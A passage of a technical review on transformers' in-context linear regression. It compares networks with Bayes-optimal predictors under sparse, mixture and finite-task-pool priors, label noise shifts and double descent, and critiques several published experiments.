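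Doubling the label to 4 changes the possibilities to $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and the first has probability 0.995. The prediction for the same query changes to 1.95, whereas every predictor that is linear in the labels would have doubled its earlier answer, to −1.09. Rescaling the labels is therefore a useful test for non-Gaussian priors, as long as the rescaled labels stay within the training range.

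For general sparse weights, let $S$ be a possible set of nonzero positions and $X_S$ the corresponding columns of $X$. If the nonzero weights come from $N(0, 1)$ and every $S$ is equally likely, the posterior mean is

$$\hat w = \sum_S p(S \mid X, y)\, \hat w_S, \qquad p(S \mid X, y) \propto N\!\left(y;\ 0,\ X_S X_S^\top + \sigma^2 I\right),$$

where $\hat w_S$ is the ridge estimate with $\lambda = \sigma^2$ on the columns in $S$ and zero elsewhere. The number of sets grows quickly with $d$, so experimenters often compare networks with the Lasso instead, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The Lasso is only the posterior mode under a different prior, with independent Laplace-distributed weights.

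Garg and colleagues trained a network on noiseless tasks with three nonzero weights in 20 dimensions. The table also includes values derived from theory.

| Predictor | Error at 5 examples | Error at 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |
| Least squares (the floor for ridge and gradient descent from zero) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Lasso | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Transformer | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Bayes predictor for the sparse prior | 0 | 0 |

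The transformer's error of 0.09 is far below 0.50, the lowest error that any estimator confined to the span of the examples can reach, so the result rules out all such estimators. This is one of the clearest separations available on isotropic inputs, and it needs no fitted parameters.

The last row of the table shows that the transformer is not the Bayes predictor either. The exact posterior mean is easy to find with noiseless labels and these dimensions, although Panwar and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, describe it as apparently intractable. There are only 1,140 possible sets of three positions, and with four or more examples, only the correct set fits all the labels exactly, with probability one. The Bayes predictor makes no error once it has four examples, whereas the transformer's error at five examples is 0.58. The transformer has evidently learned to exploit sparsity, but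 only about as well as the Lasso does. The general theory that Panwar and colleagues cite gives a bound of about 15 examples for exact recovery by convex methods like the Lasso.

The same problem affects their experiment with weights of +1 or −1. In 20 dimensions there are about a million such weight vectors, and a single noiseless label almost surely identifies the correct one, so the Bayes predictor needs one example. The network's error instead followed that of a method that minimises the largest absolute weight, which needs about 10 examples. To match the Bayes predictor, the network would have to resolve differences between labels of about $10^{-5}$. In a version with 8 dimensions, Panwar and colleagues found that the network closely agreed with posterior means estimated by random sampling. They acknowledge that those estimates are approximate, and any estimate that is still wrong after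 one noiseless label has not converged.

Adding label noise during training would make these tests fairer. Many sparse or sign vectors would then remain plausible after a few examples, and the posterior mean would vary smoothly with the labels. An experimenter could still compute that mean exactly by summing over 1,140 sets of nonzero coordinates in the sparse problem, or over 256 sign vectors in 8 dimensions.

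A transformer that performs like the Lasso could be using one of several algorithms. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) proves that a transformer can implement a form of learned iterative thresholding, which alternates gradient steps with shrinking small weights to zero. Thresholding takes the estimate out of the span, so a span test can distinguish this algorithm from plain gradient descent. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* analyses another possibility, in which the network preprocesses the data before taking gradient steps. When there are at least about as many examples as dimensions, the excess error of this method scales as $s/n$ for $s$ nonzero weights, up to logarithmic factors, while that of least squares, ridge regression and plain gradient descent scales as $d/n$. But the theorem requires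 $n$ to be at least of order $s^3 d^{2/3}$, which is about 200 for three nonzero weights in 20 dimensions, so it offers little guidance on prompts of 5 or 10 examples.

### Mixtures of task families

The best evidence for Bayesian prediction comes from priors for which the exact posterior mean is both computable and smooth. Panwar and colleagues trained a network on noiseless tasks in 10 dimensions whose first weight was +3 or −3 with equal probability. The other nine weights came from $N(0, 1)$. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the two families' own Bayes predictors:

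$$\hat w = \beta_1 \hat w_1 + \beta_2 \hat w_2, \qquad \beta_i \propto p(y \mid X, \text{family } i).$$

After one example, with first coordinate $a$, squared length $r^2$ in the other coordinates and label $y$, the estimate of the first weight under the mixture prior is $3\tanh(3ay/r^2)$. For $a = 1$, $r^2 = 9$ and $y = 3$ this is 2.28, while generalised ridge regression with the same prior mean and covariance gives 1.5. Doubling the label doubles the ridge estimate to 3.0 but raises the mixture estimate only to 2.89, so the test can distinguish the mixture predictor from every predictor that is linear in the labels. Unlike in the sparse problem, both families remain possible until the tenth example, so the comparison covers a long range of prompts on which the correct answer is uncertain.

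The network's errors almost exactly matched those of the mixture's posterior mean, and its implied weights were almost identical to the posterior mean's at every prompt length. A predictor that first picked the likelier family would differ visibly. In the example above, it would estimate the first weight as 3, although the probability of that family is only 0.88. Panwar and colleagues therefore dispute Bai and colleagues' description of transformers as selecting an algorithm for each prompt. The two accounts predict nearly the same outputs once a prompt has made one family almost certain, so only short prompts can distinguish them.

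In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) used a mixture of two task families, one of which contains the other. Half of their noiseless training tasks had $d$ Gaussian weights, and the other half had nonzero weights only in the first $d/2$ coordinates. If a test task comes from the simpler family and the number of examples is at least $d/2$ but below $d$, least squares on all the coordinates and least squares on the first half both fit the examples exactly, but their predictions differ. With 12 examples in 20 dimensions, least squares on all the coordinates misses 40% of the label variance on average, while least squares on the first half predicts the labels exactly.

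The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the second method. On tasks with all $d$ weights nonzero, they matched ordinary least squares. The Bayes predictor behaves the same way. With more than $d/2$ noiseless examples, the first half of the coordinates can almost never exactly fit labels from a task in the larger family, so an exact fit makes the simpler family practically certain.

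A control experiment traces the preference to the training tasks. When Deora and colleagues trained a network only on tasks with all $d$ weights, it did not prefer the simpler solution on the same kind of prompt. Panwar and colleagues found a similar effect with functions built from sine and cosine waves. A network trained on a single family showed no preference for low frequencies, one trained on a mixture in which low frequencies were common preferred them, and one trained on a mixture weighted toward high frequencies had the opposite preference. Changing only the training distribution is a stronger test than comparing one network with a list of predictors, because a general tendency of transformers toward simple solutions would appear regardless of the training distribution.

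*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) tests a mixture of ordinary linear regression and regression on $\tanh(x)$, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. It reports that the coefficients implied by the transformer's outputs matched those of the Bayes mixture. However, the coefficients were averaged over 2,000 sets of examples, which can hide errors that cancel between prompts.

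### Why depth matters more for some priors

The prior also affects how to interpret a depth experiment. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) compares networks that pass the same total amount of information between tokens, either in one layer or spread over several. It proves that spreading it over several layers brings no advantage for Gaussian priors. The proof assumes very long prompts with isotropic inputs, for which $X^\top X/n$ is nearly the identity and no matrix needs inverting. Akyürek and colleagues did find a depth effect with a Gaussian prior, but on prompts of fewer than eight examples, where the inversion is the hard part.

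Raj and Reddy then constructed a prior for which depth should help even on long prompts. Each coordinate is a node of a binary tree, and each task has one nonzero weight per level. The sign of that weight determines which of the two nodes below it has the next nonzero weight, so a network that has found the first sign can use it to select the next coordinate to examine. Under a Gaussian prior, the labels do not help with this selection, because the posterior covariance does not depend on them.

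In Raj and Reddy's experiments with linear attention, three designs performed almost equally under a Gaussian prior: a deep network, a single layer with feed-forward blocks, and a single layer without them. Under the tree prior, the deep network was best and the plain single layer, which can only apply a fixed matrix to its estimate of $w$, was worst. The deep network also beat the best one-layer strategy they could find numerically, so it must have used early results to decide what to extract later. But its error was higher than that of a simple hand-designed strategy that follows the signs down the tree, so it had not reached the Bayes predictor.

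## Changed noise levels

Noisier labels call for more shrinkage, so an experimenter can train a network at one noise level, test it at another and check whether its shrinkage changes. Suppose the prior variance is 1, and the noise variance is 0.25 in training and 1 at test. Along a direction with $s^2 = 1$, a shrinkage factor $g$ gives an expected squared error of $(1-g)^2 + g^2$ at the test noise level. Four predictors then behave as follows.

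| Predictor | Shrinkage factor at test | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ridge with the training penalty, λ = 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Ridge with the test penalty, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Bayes predictor that allows both noise levels and infers which one applies | between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the labels | at least 0.50 |

If all the training prompts had noise variance 0.25, the Bayes predictor for that training distribution treats the noise level as known. It keeps $\lambda = 0.25$ and a factor of 0.8 however noisy the test labels are. A network that stays at 0.8 instead of moving to 0.5 is therefore behaving as this predictor does.

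Gradient descent with a fixed step size and number of steps does not adapt to the noise level either, because its shrinkage factors depend only on the inputs. More noise still enlarges existing differences between fixed predictors, because the disagreement formula contains the term $\sigma^2/s^2$. Along a weak direction with $s^2 = 0.05$, least squares and ridge with $\lambda = 0.25$ disagree by 4.2 at the training noise level and by 14.6 at the test level.

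### The error peak when examples equal dimensions

On noisy prompts, least squares has a distinctive error curve that rises steeply as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions, then falls again. Statisticians call this shape double descent because the error falls once before the peak and again after it.

The cause is the smallest singular value. Least squares divides the noise along each direction by $s_i$, so it multiplies the noise variance by $1/s_i^2$. In 20 dimensions, the smallest nonzero $s_i^2$ of an isotropic Gaussian prompt is typically around 2.7 with 10 examples and 4.6 with 40. With exactly 20 examples its median is only about 0.015, so the noise variance in that direction typically grows more than sixtyfold. For the prior $N(0, I)$, the expected error per dimension on a noiseless query label is

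$$1 - \frac{n}{d} + \frac{\sigma^2 n}{d(d-n-1)} \quad (n < d-1), \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d-1} \quad (n > d+1).$$

For the three prompt lengths in between, the expectation is infinite. The expected error of ridge regression stays finite because its factor $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ goes to zero faster than $s$ does. Ridge multiplies the noise variance in any direction by at most $1/(4\lambda)$. The table gives errors for $d = 20$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, with approximate values for ridge from random matrix theory.

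| Examples | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 0.25 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Even a penalty a quarter of the correct size removes the peak. A clear peak therefore indicates a predictor with almost no regularisation, but the lack of one is weak evidence of which penalty a network uses.

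Garg and colleagues ran this test on a network they had trained on noiseless 20-dimensional problems, adding noise of variance 1 to the example labels. The network's error closely followed that of least squares, except near 20 examples, and showed the double-descent peak. This rules out ridge regression with the test penalty of 1, any predictor that infers the noise level well from the prompt, and gradient descent stopped early enough to act as a substantial ridge penalty.

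The Bayes predictor for noiseless training would produce this result, since it is least squares. Garg and colleagues note that a network trained without noise cannot be expected to learn the regularised solution. But the peak does not show that the network computes least squares exactly, because a ridge penalty of 0.01 would still give an error above 1 at 20 examples. A penalty of 0.1 would leave almost no peak.

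The height of the peak is hard to measure because the expected error of least squares is infinite at 20 examples. Its average error over any finite set of prompts therefore depends heavily on a few badly conditioned ones. Evaluating the network and least squares on the same prompts, or reporting medians, would make the comparison more reliable.

### One penalty for each training distribution

Akyürek and colleagues changed the noise in training as well as in testing, varying both the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\tau^2$ in 8 dimensions. For each combination, they compared the network's predictions with those of ridge regression at several penalties, averaged over prompts with fewer than 8 examples. The penalty that best matched the network's predictions was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ in every case.

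Whether this is adaptation depends on whether one network produced all the results. The paper describes adding noise to the training data but does not state outright that each setting had its own network. Separate networks are the natural reading, and Bai and colleagues also describe the result as near-optimal prediction at a fixed noise level. A single network would have had to infer both variances from at most seven labels, too few to do so reliably. If the networks were separate, the grid shows that training sets the penalty to its Bayes-optimal value, but not that a trained network can change its penalty when the noise changes.

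Training one network per noise level and testing every network at every level would distinguish fixed from adaptive regularisation. The best-fitting penalty would depend on the network's training noise if regularisation is fixed, and on the noise in the test prompt if it is adaptive.

Bai and colleagues tested part of such a design by training separate networks at noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, in 20 dimensions with task weights drawn from $N(0, I/20)$. The optimal ridge penalties are 0.2 and 5, respectively, when the loss sums the squared errors. Each network was close to optimal at the noise level it was trained on and clearly worse at the other, as expected if each had learned a fixed amount of regularisation.

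Theory gives an idea of how large the loss should be. With 20 examples, a noiseless query and errors scaled so that always predicting zero gives 1, the four combinations are approximately:

| Test noise | Ridge, λ = 0.2 | Ridge, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.40 |

Ridge regression with the low-noise penalty does worse on the noisier prompts than always predicting zero. Bai and colleagues also use 20 examples in 20 dimensions to compare the two tasks directly, which is a good choice because the penalty matters most at that length.

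In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan (2025) set the weights of a one-layer model by a formula meant to approximate ridge regression, with the penalty fixed for a noise standard deviation of 0.1. As the test noise increased, the model moved further from the Bayes predictor for the new noise level, though longer prompts reduced the effect. The experiment shows how a fixed rule behaves under a noise shift, but it doesn't show what rule training would produce, because the weights were not trained.

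Demir and Doğan could repair much of the damage by changing the attention temperature, a number that divides the attention scores. For isotropic inputs and tasks, their best temperature turns the layer into approximately one gradient step of size

$$\eta = \frac{1}{n + d + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the test noise. In high dimensions this agrees with the optimal step size of Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma for a network trained at that noise level. The correction closes the gap to the Bayes predictor at high noise, where $\lambda$ is much larger than $s^2$ and ridge regression is itself nearly a multiple of $X^\top y$. But the experimenter has to know the test noise and set the temperature, so this is not an instance of the network inferring the noise level.

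### The Bayes predictor for mixed noise

A network has a reason to infer the noise level only if that level varies between training prompts. Suppose each prompt has noise variance $\sigma_k^2$ with probability $\pi_k$, and the same level applies to all its labels. For a known level, the posterior mean is ridge regression with $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2/\tau^2$. Averaging over the unknown level gives

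$$\hat w = \sum_k p(k \mid X, y)\, \hat w_{\lambda_k}, \qquad p(k \mid X, y) \propto \pi_k\, N\!\left(y;\ 0,\ \tau^2 XX^\top + \sigma_k^2 I\right).$$

The second formula holds because, given the inputs and the noise level, $y = Xw + \varepsilon$ is Gaussian with that covariance. For a continuous range of noise levels, the sum becomes an integral. Deora and colleagues obtain a similar weighted average of least-squares solutions for their mixture of task families.

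Each ridge estimate is linear in the labels, but the weights depend on the squares of the labels, so their weighted average is not linear. Neither ridge regression with a fixed penalty nor gradient descent with fixed settings can reproduce it.

Most of the evidence about the noise comes from residuals, the parts of the labels that no linear function can fit. With $n > d$, the label vector has $n-d$ independent directions that contain only noise. Take 16 examples in 8 dimensions, with noise variances of 0.25 and 1 equally likely. The sum of squared residuals has an expected value of 2 at the lower level and 8 at the higher one. Judged by the residuals alone, the log odds in favour of the lower level are

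$$4 \ln 4 - 1.5\,\mathrm{RSS},$$

where RSS is that sum. At RSS = 2 the lower level has probability 0.93, and at RSS = 8 it has probability 0.002.

The label-rescaling test for non-Gaussian priors therefore works here too. Doubling every label in a prompt with RSS = 2 raises the RSS to 8. Along a direction with $s^2 = 1$, the shrinkage factor then falls from 0.78 to 0.50, so the predicted coefficient rises by about 29%, whereas any predictor linear in the labels would double it. Both prompts are plausible under the training distribution, as long as the doubled coefficients are.

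However, the prompt can be too short or too long for this test. With no more examples than dimensions, least squares fits every label exactly and leaves no residuals. The size of the labels is then the only evidence about the noise, and it also depends on the unknown task. With very many isotropic examples, the noise level is easy to infer but hardly affects the predictions, because every $s_i^2$ is far above $\lambda$. Skewed inputs avoid both problems because a long prompt provides enough residuals to identify the noise, and predictions along its weak directions still show which penalty the network uses.

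### Networks trained on mixed noise

Bai and colleagues trained a single network with the GPT-2 architecture on an equal mixture of noise levels 0.1 and 0.5. Its error nearly matched that of the optimal ridge predictor for each level, at every prompt length up to 40. With 20 examples, it also did better on the two levels together than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. A second network, trained on four noise levels and using a different attention function, also came close to the best predictor at both 0.1 and 0.5. The mixed-noise networks therefore cannot be using a fixed penalty. Since the networks trained at one level did not adapt, the ability to adapt must come from the variety of noise levels in training and not from the architecture alone.

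Bai and colleagues call this in-context algorithm selection and construct a transformer that does it. The transformer splits the prompt's examples into training and validation sets, fits ridge regression to the training set with each of $K$ penalties, and uses a penalty with nearly the lowest validation error. They prove that the transformer's error exceeds that of the Bayes predictor by at most a term of order $(\log K/N)^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The number of layers it needs is proportional to $\log N$, and the number of attention heads is proportional to $K$.

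The theorem shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that the trained networks do. The Bayes average uses all the examples both to fit the weights and to infer the noise, so shuffling the examples does not change its prediction. The construction uses some examples for fitting and others for validation, so moving an example between the two parts can change its prediction. It should also do relatively badly on short prompts, which have too few validation examples to choose the penalty reliably. The GPT-2 network's near-optimal error at every length is therefore some evidence for the Bayes average over explicit validation. Error curves alone cannot establish which procedure the network uses, because the two converge as prompts grow.

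Vladymyrov and colleagues tested more noise levels on a simpler architecture. They trained attention networks without softmax on prompts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions. They drew each prompt's noise standard deviation either uniformly between zero and a maximum, which they set as high as 7, or from a small set such as {1, 3}. Their main measure is the network's error minus the error of a ridge predictor given the true noise level. That predictor is the posterior mean for the given noise level, so the measure equals how far the network's predictions are from the predictor's.

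They compared the networks with three ridge baselines:

- one with a single constant penalty, tuned to each noise distribution;
- one that estimates the noise variance from the prompt as $\mathrm{RSS}/(n-d)$;
- a version of the second that multiplies this estimate by a tuned factor and caps it at a tuned maximum.

Networks with two layers behaved as if they used one intermediate noise level for all prompts. Those with three or more did much better across the whole range. Four-layer networks outperformed the untuned adaptive baseline when the maximum noise level was 4 or more, and networks with five or more layers matched or outperformed the tuned version.

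GD++, the variant of gradient descent that converges quickly on skewed inputs, did not adapt to the noise level at any depth. It performed like ridge regression with one constant penalty. This is because its update rule transforms the inputs using only the inputs, and changes the labels by adding terms that are linear in the labels. Its final prediction is therefore linear in the labels, with shrinkage factors that cannot depend on the noise.

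The unrestricted networks avoid this limit with two additional terms. One rescales the labels by a factor that depends on their sum of squares, so larger labels can lead to more shrinkage. The other mixes labels into the inputs, which makes later gradient steps smaller when the residuals are large. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that the rescaling term is enough for a two-layer network to reach the optimal ridge predictor for two noise levels, in the limit of very long prompts with suitably scaled inputs.

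Doubling the task vector without changing the noise separates these two signals, because the labels grow but the residuals stay the same. A network that estimates noise from the overall size of the labels would shrink its estimate of the task vector more. The Bayes predictor's shrinkage would hardly change, as long as the prompt has enough residuals to identify the noise.

Neither adaptive baseline is the Bayes predictor, so a network that outperforms them is not necessarily Bayes-optimal. The exact posterior mean is easy to compute, although Vladymyrov and colleagues say the problem has no obvious closed-form solution. For the set {1, 3}, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of two ridge estimates, and for the uniform distribution it is a one-dimensional integral. Comparing the networks with the posterior mean would have tested the Bayesian account directly.

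After training at noise standard deviations of 1 and 3, the networks with unrestricted weight matrices had lower error at those levels but higher error at other levels than the networks restricted to diagonal matrices. The exact Bayes predictor for this training distribution is a weighted average of the ridge predictions with penalties 1 and 9. When the noise standard deviation is 2, the residuals usually lead it to assign a probability near 1 to level 3, so it uses a penalty near 9, although 4 would be best. Poor performance at the untrained level is therefore again compatible with Bayesian prediction, and smooth interpolation between levels would be evidence against it.

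### Noise that is not Gaussian

Some recent work changes the shape of the noise distribution. In a 2025 study, Cheng and others found that transformers outperformed the baselines under Gaussian, uniform, exponential and Poisson label noise, according to *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Cao and colleagues argue that some of those baselines were unsuited to the noise. They trained and tested 12-layer networks on Bernoulli, exponential, gamma, Poisson and Student-t noise, and compared them with least squares, ridge regression and regression that minimises absolute errors.

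The Student-t results are the most informative. This distribution is symmetric around zero but produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian, particularly when its degrees-of-freedom parameter is small. With 2 degrees of freedom, the noise has infinite variance, and least squares and ridge regression did not improve as prompts grew longer. The network did improve, and it clearly outperformed every baseline. With 3 degrees of freedom, the variance is finite, and the network performed about as well as the baselines.

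The mixed-noise calculation explains how a Bayes predictor would gain an advantage here. Student-t noise is equivalent to Gaussian noise whose variance $v_i$ is drawn separately for each example. If the variances were known, the posterior mean would be a weighted form of ridge regression,

$$\hat w_V = \left(X^\top V^{-1} X + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2} I\right)^{-1} X^\top V^{-1} y, \qquad V = \mathrm{diag}(v_1, \ldots, v_n),$$

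which gives noisy examples less weight. The Bayes predictor averages this estimate over the posterior distribution of the variances. An example with a very large residual probably has a large $v_i$, so it has little influence.

Moving a single label would test for this directly. As the label moves further from the value the other examples suggest, a ridge prediction changes in proportion, without limit. The prediction under Student-t noise changes at first, then returns towards what it would be without that example. Cao and colleagues conclude that no classical estimator with a fixed loss can explain the network's behaviour, but their baselines did not include regression with a Student-t likelihood, a standard robust method. Without that comparison, or one with a posterior mean computed by sampling, the result rules out least squares and ridge but does not show how close the network is to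 optimal.

The other four noise distributions provide weaker evidence, because their means are not zero and the baselines have no intercept. Poisson noise with rate 3, for example, has variance 3 and mean 3. In a regression with centred inputs and no intercept, the constant offset acts as additional noise and raises the mean squared noise from 3 to 12. A network can learn the offset in training and subtract it without inferring anything about the noise in the prompt. This could explain why the network's advantage grew with the Poisson rate. For exponential noise, there is also the constraint that every residual must be positive. Minimising absolute errors ignores this constraint, so it is not the maximum-likelihood method that Cao and colleagues take it to be.

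The paper is also inconsistent about the training loss, describing the noise experiments as using absolute error but elsewhere attributing the results to networks trained on squared error. The best prediction is the posterior mean under squared error and the posterior median under absolute error. These are equal for Gaussian posteriors but can differ when the noise is skewed, so comparing a network with the Bayes predictor requires knowing which loss the network was trained on.

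## Training on a finite pool of tasks and testing on new ones

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on a new task in every prompt, so remembering particular tasks never helped them during training. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed pool of $M$ weight vectors, the tasks, from $N(0, I_8)$ before training. For each training prompt, they picked one of these vectors at random and combined it with new inputs and new label noise, so tasks repeated with new data each time.

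They then tested the trained network on new prompts, some built from pool tasks and some from fresh tasks drawn from $N(0, I_8)$. Each kind of prompt has a different optimal Bayes predictor. For fresh tasks it is ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2 = 0.25$, as before. For pool tasks it is the pool predictor, which is also the only predictor that minimises the training loss.

### The pool predictor

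The prior gives each pool vector $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(M)}$ a probability of $1/M$ and every other vector a probability of zero. Under Gaussian noise, the likelihood of the labels given $w^{(i)}$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert y - Xw^{(i)}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. By Bayes' rule the factors $1/M$ cancel, and the posterior mean is a likelihood-weighted average of the pool:

$$\hat w_{\mathrm{pool}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert y - Xw^{(i)}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} \exp\left(-\lVert y - Xw^{(l)}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)} .$$

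Before the first example, all the weights $p_i$ are equal, so the estimate is the average of the pool, whereas ridge regression starts from zero. As examples accumulate, the weight concentrates on the vectors that fit them best.

A one-dimensional case shows how much the two predictors can differ. Let the pool be $\{-1, +1\}$ and the noise variance 0.25, and give both predictors one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. The prediction from task $+1$ is off by 0.5 and the prediction from task $-1$ is off by 1.5, so the tasks' likelihoods are proportional to $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ and $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$. The posterior probability of $+1$ is 0.982. For the query $x = 1$, the pool predictor gives $0.982 - 0.018 = 0.96$. Ridge regression gives $0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40$.

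More data of the same kind does not close the gap. After 16 examples with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, ridge regression predicts 0.49 and the pool predictor predicts 1.00. The examples now clearly support a weight near 0.5, but the pool predictor's prior excludes that value, so it converges to the nearest weight the prior allows.

### Why fresh tasks separate the two predictors better

On pool tasks, the pool predictor is the Bayes predictor, so its disagreement with ridge regression equals ridge's extra error and cannot exceed ridge's total error. The pool predictor does better mainly because it identifies the task, which takes more examples in a larger pool. Based on the information in the labels at this noise level, identifying one task out of 64 takes about three examples, and one out of $2^{15}$ takes about nine. Random matrix theory gives ridge an error per dimension of about 0.64 after three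 examples and 0.12 after nine. With a larger pool, ridge's error is therefore already smaller by the time the task is identified, so the two predictors can disagree less. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the pool predictor's estimate on any fixed prompt converges to the ridge estimate as the pool size $M$ goes to infinity.

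On fresh tasks, ridge is the Bayes predictor, and the disagreement equals the pool predictor's extra error. More examples cannot remove this error, because with isotropic inputs the pool predictor converges to the pool vector closest to the true task. In 8 dimensions, the squared distance from the true task to that vector, divided by $d$, is roughly 0.28 for a pool of $2^{10}$ tasks, 0.12 for $2^{15}$ and 0.05 for $2^{20}$. This value shrinks in proportion to $M^{-2/d}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many tasks in 8 dimensions and about a thousand times as many in 20.

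Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) also conclude, in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, that the pool predictor needs a number of tasks exponential in the dimension to do well on new ones. They propose measuring memorisation as a predictor's error on fresh tasks minus its error on pool tasks. Averaged over randomly drawn pools, this difference is zero for ridge regression, which uses only the prompt, and also for least squares, a single gradient step and always predicting zero. The measure can therefore detect that a network has memorised its pool, but it cannot identify which estimator a network uses if it has not.

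### From the pool predictor to ridge regression

The main network of Raventós and colleagues, the "base model", has 8 layers, 2 attention heads and 128-dimensional hidden states. They trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts, or 128 million prompts in all. Each task appears in about two million prompts when the pool has 64 tasks, and still in about 3,900 when it has $2^{15}$.

With pools of up to about $2^6$ tasks, the network's error closely followed that of the pool predictor. The network was nearly optimal on pool tasks and much worse than ridge regression on fresh ones. With larger pools, it moved away from the pool predictor and toward ridge on both kinds of task. It then did much better than the pool predictor on fresh tasks, but its training loss was higher than the pool predictor's would have been. The pool predictor also approaches ridge as $M$ grows, but far more slowly.

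Garg and colleagues had run a smaller version of this experiment in 2022, with noiseless tasks in 20 dimensions. When they trained on only 1,000 distinct weight vectors, the network still learned something about new tasks. With 10,000, its error was close to that of the network trained on 32 million. They calculated that the best of 10,000 random vectors would have an error of about 0.5 on a new task. The network's error was far lower, so looking up the nearest stored task cannot explain this result either.

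A separate run limited the number of complete prompts instead, so the inputs repeated as well as the tasks. The network then needed about a million distinct prompts to perform nearly as well as one trained without limits. Ten thousand tasks are therefore enough only if the inputs keep changing.

Garg and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so their result with 10,000 vectors has two possible explanations. The network may have settled on a general method, or it may have been on its way to memorising the pool when training stopped.

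### Defining the threshold by direction

Raventós and colleagues told these explanations apart by training on more prompts while keeping the pool of tasks fixed. They raised the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, which doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per task. They measured the network's disagreement with each Bayes predictor, averaged over the 16 prompt positions and divided by $d$.

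For pools of between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks, more training on the same tasks moved the network toward the pool predictor and away from ridge regression, on both pool and fresh tasks. Above the task-diversity threshold, which lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, more training moved the network closer to ridge on both, although one would expect it to favor the pool predictor whatever the size of the pool. To locate the threshold, Raventós and colleagues plot the disagreement with ridge on fresh tasks against $M$, with one curve for each amount of training, and find where the curves cross.

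A threshold defined by a level of error would be easier to measure but harder to interpret. Suppose two networks finish training equally close to ridge. One is slowly memorising its pool and would match the pool predictor after ten times as much data, while the other is still converging to ridge. Any cutoff on the error puts both on the same side, but doubling the data would move the first away from ridge and the second toward it. The boundary set by a cutoff would also depend on the length of training. Networks with up to $2^{14}$ tasks move away from ridge as training continues, so some that pass the cutoff after 128 million prompts would fail it after 512 million.

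*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows a similar change of direction during training in a theoretical model. In 10 dimensions with 10 training tasks, the error on test prompts eventually rises as the training error falls, but with 100 tasks both fall steadily.

The direction test covers only the training sizes that the experimenter tried, so the claim that the change becomes a sharp phase transition with unlimited data is an extrapolation. A network can also move toward ridge without moving away from the pool predictor, because shrinking approximation errors can bring it closer to both. An experimenter should therefore track both distances, on pool tasks and on new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) measures how far trained networks are from both Bayes predictors in several settings, including linear regression, and finds that the networks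 mainly behave like one or the other and move between them.

### Is the network undertrained?

The most obvious objection is that networks with large pools have not had time to memorise them. Raventós and colleagues first checked that batch size was not responsible for the result. Doubling the number of steps at batch size 256 gave the same threshold as doubling the batch size. For each pool size, runs with batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512 gave the same final result when the number of steps was adjusted so that each network saw 128 million prompts.

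They then trained a smaller network, with 4 layers and 64-dimensional hidden states, on about a billion prompts. Its threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks and did not change when they increased the data from two to eight times the original amount.

During training on a pool below the threshold, this small network first approaches ridge regression and then turns toward the pool predictor, a drift that Carroll and colleagues later studied in detail. For pools of up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the step at which it turns grows roughly as $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the pool slightly less than doubles the number of steps before the turn. If this rule held for larger pools, networks trained on them would have turned within the two million steps of the longest runs, but they kept approaching ridge to the end.

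This makes undertraining a less plausible explanation but does not rule it out. The rule breaks down at about $2^{10}$ tasks, somewhat below the threshold found from the crossing curves. The learning rate also falls to zero by the end of each run, which would suppress a late turn. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge both this decay and the finite length of their runs.

A comparison of trained weights gives some support to their reading. They averaged the weights of a small network trained on a finite pool with those of one trained on unlimited tasks, then measured the loss of the averaged network. It was hardly worse than the two originals for pools of about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, but much worse for smaller pools. Networks trained on large pools thus seem to reach the same region of weight space as those trained on unlimited tasks. However, the paired networks also shared their initial weights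 and training inputs, which probably makes such agreement more likely.

### Is the network blurring its memories?

The network might instead store the pool imprecisely. This imprecision would cover the gaps between the stored vectors, so predictions for new tasks would improve even if the network had not learned a general method.

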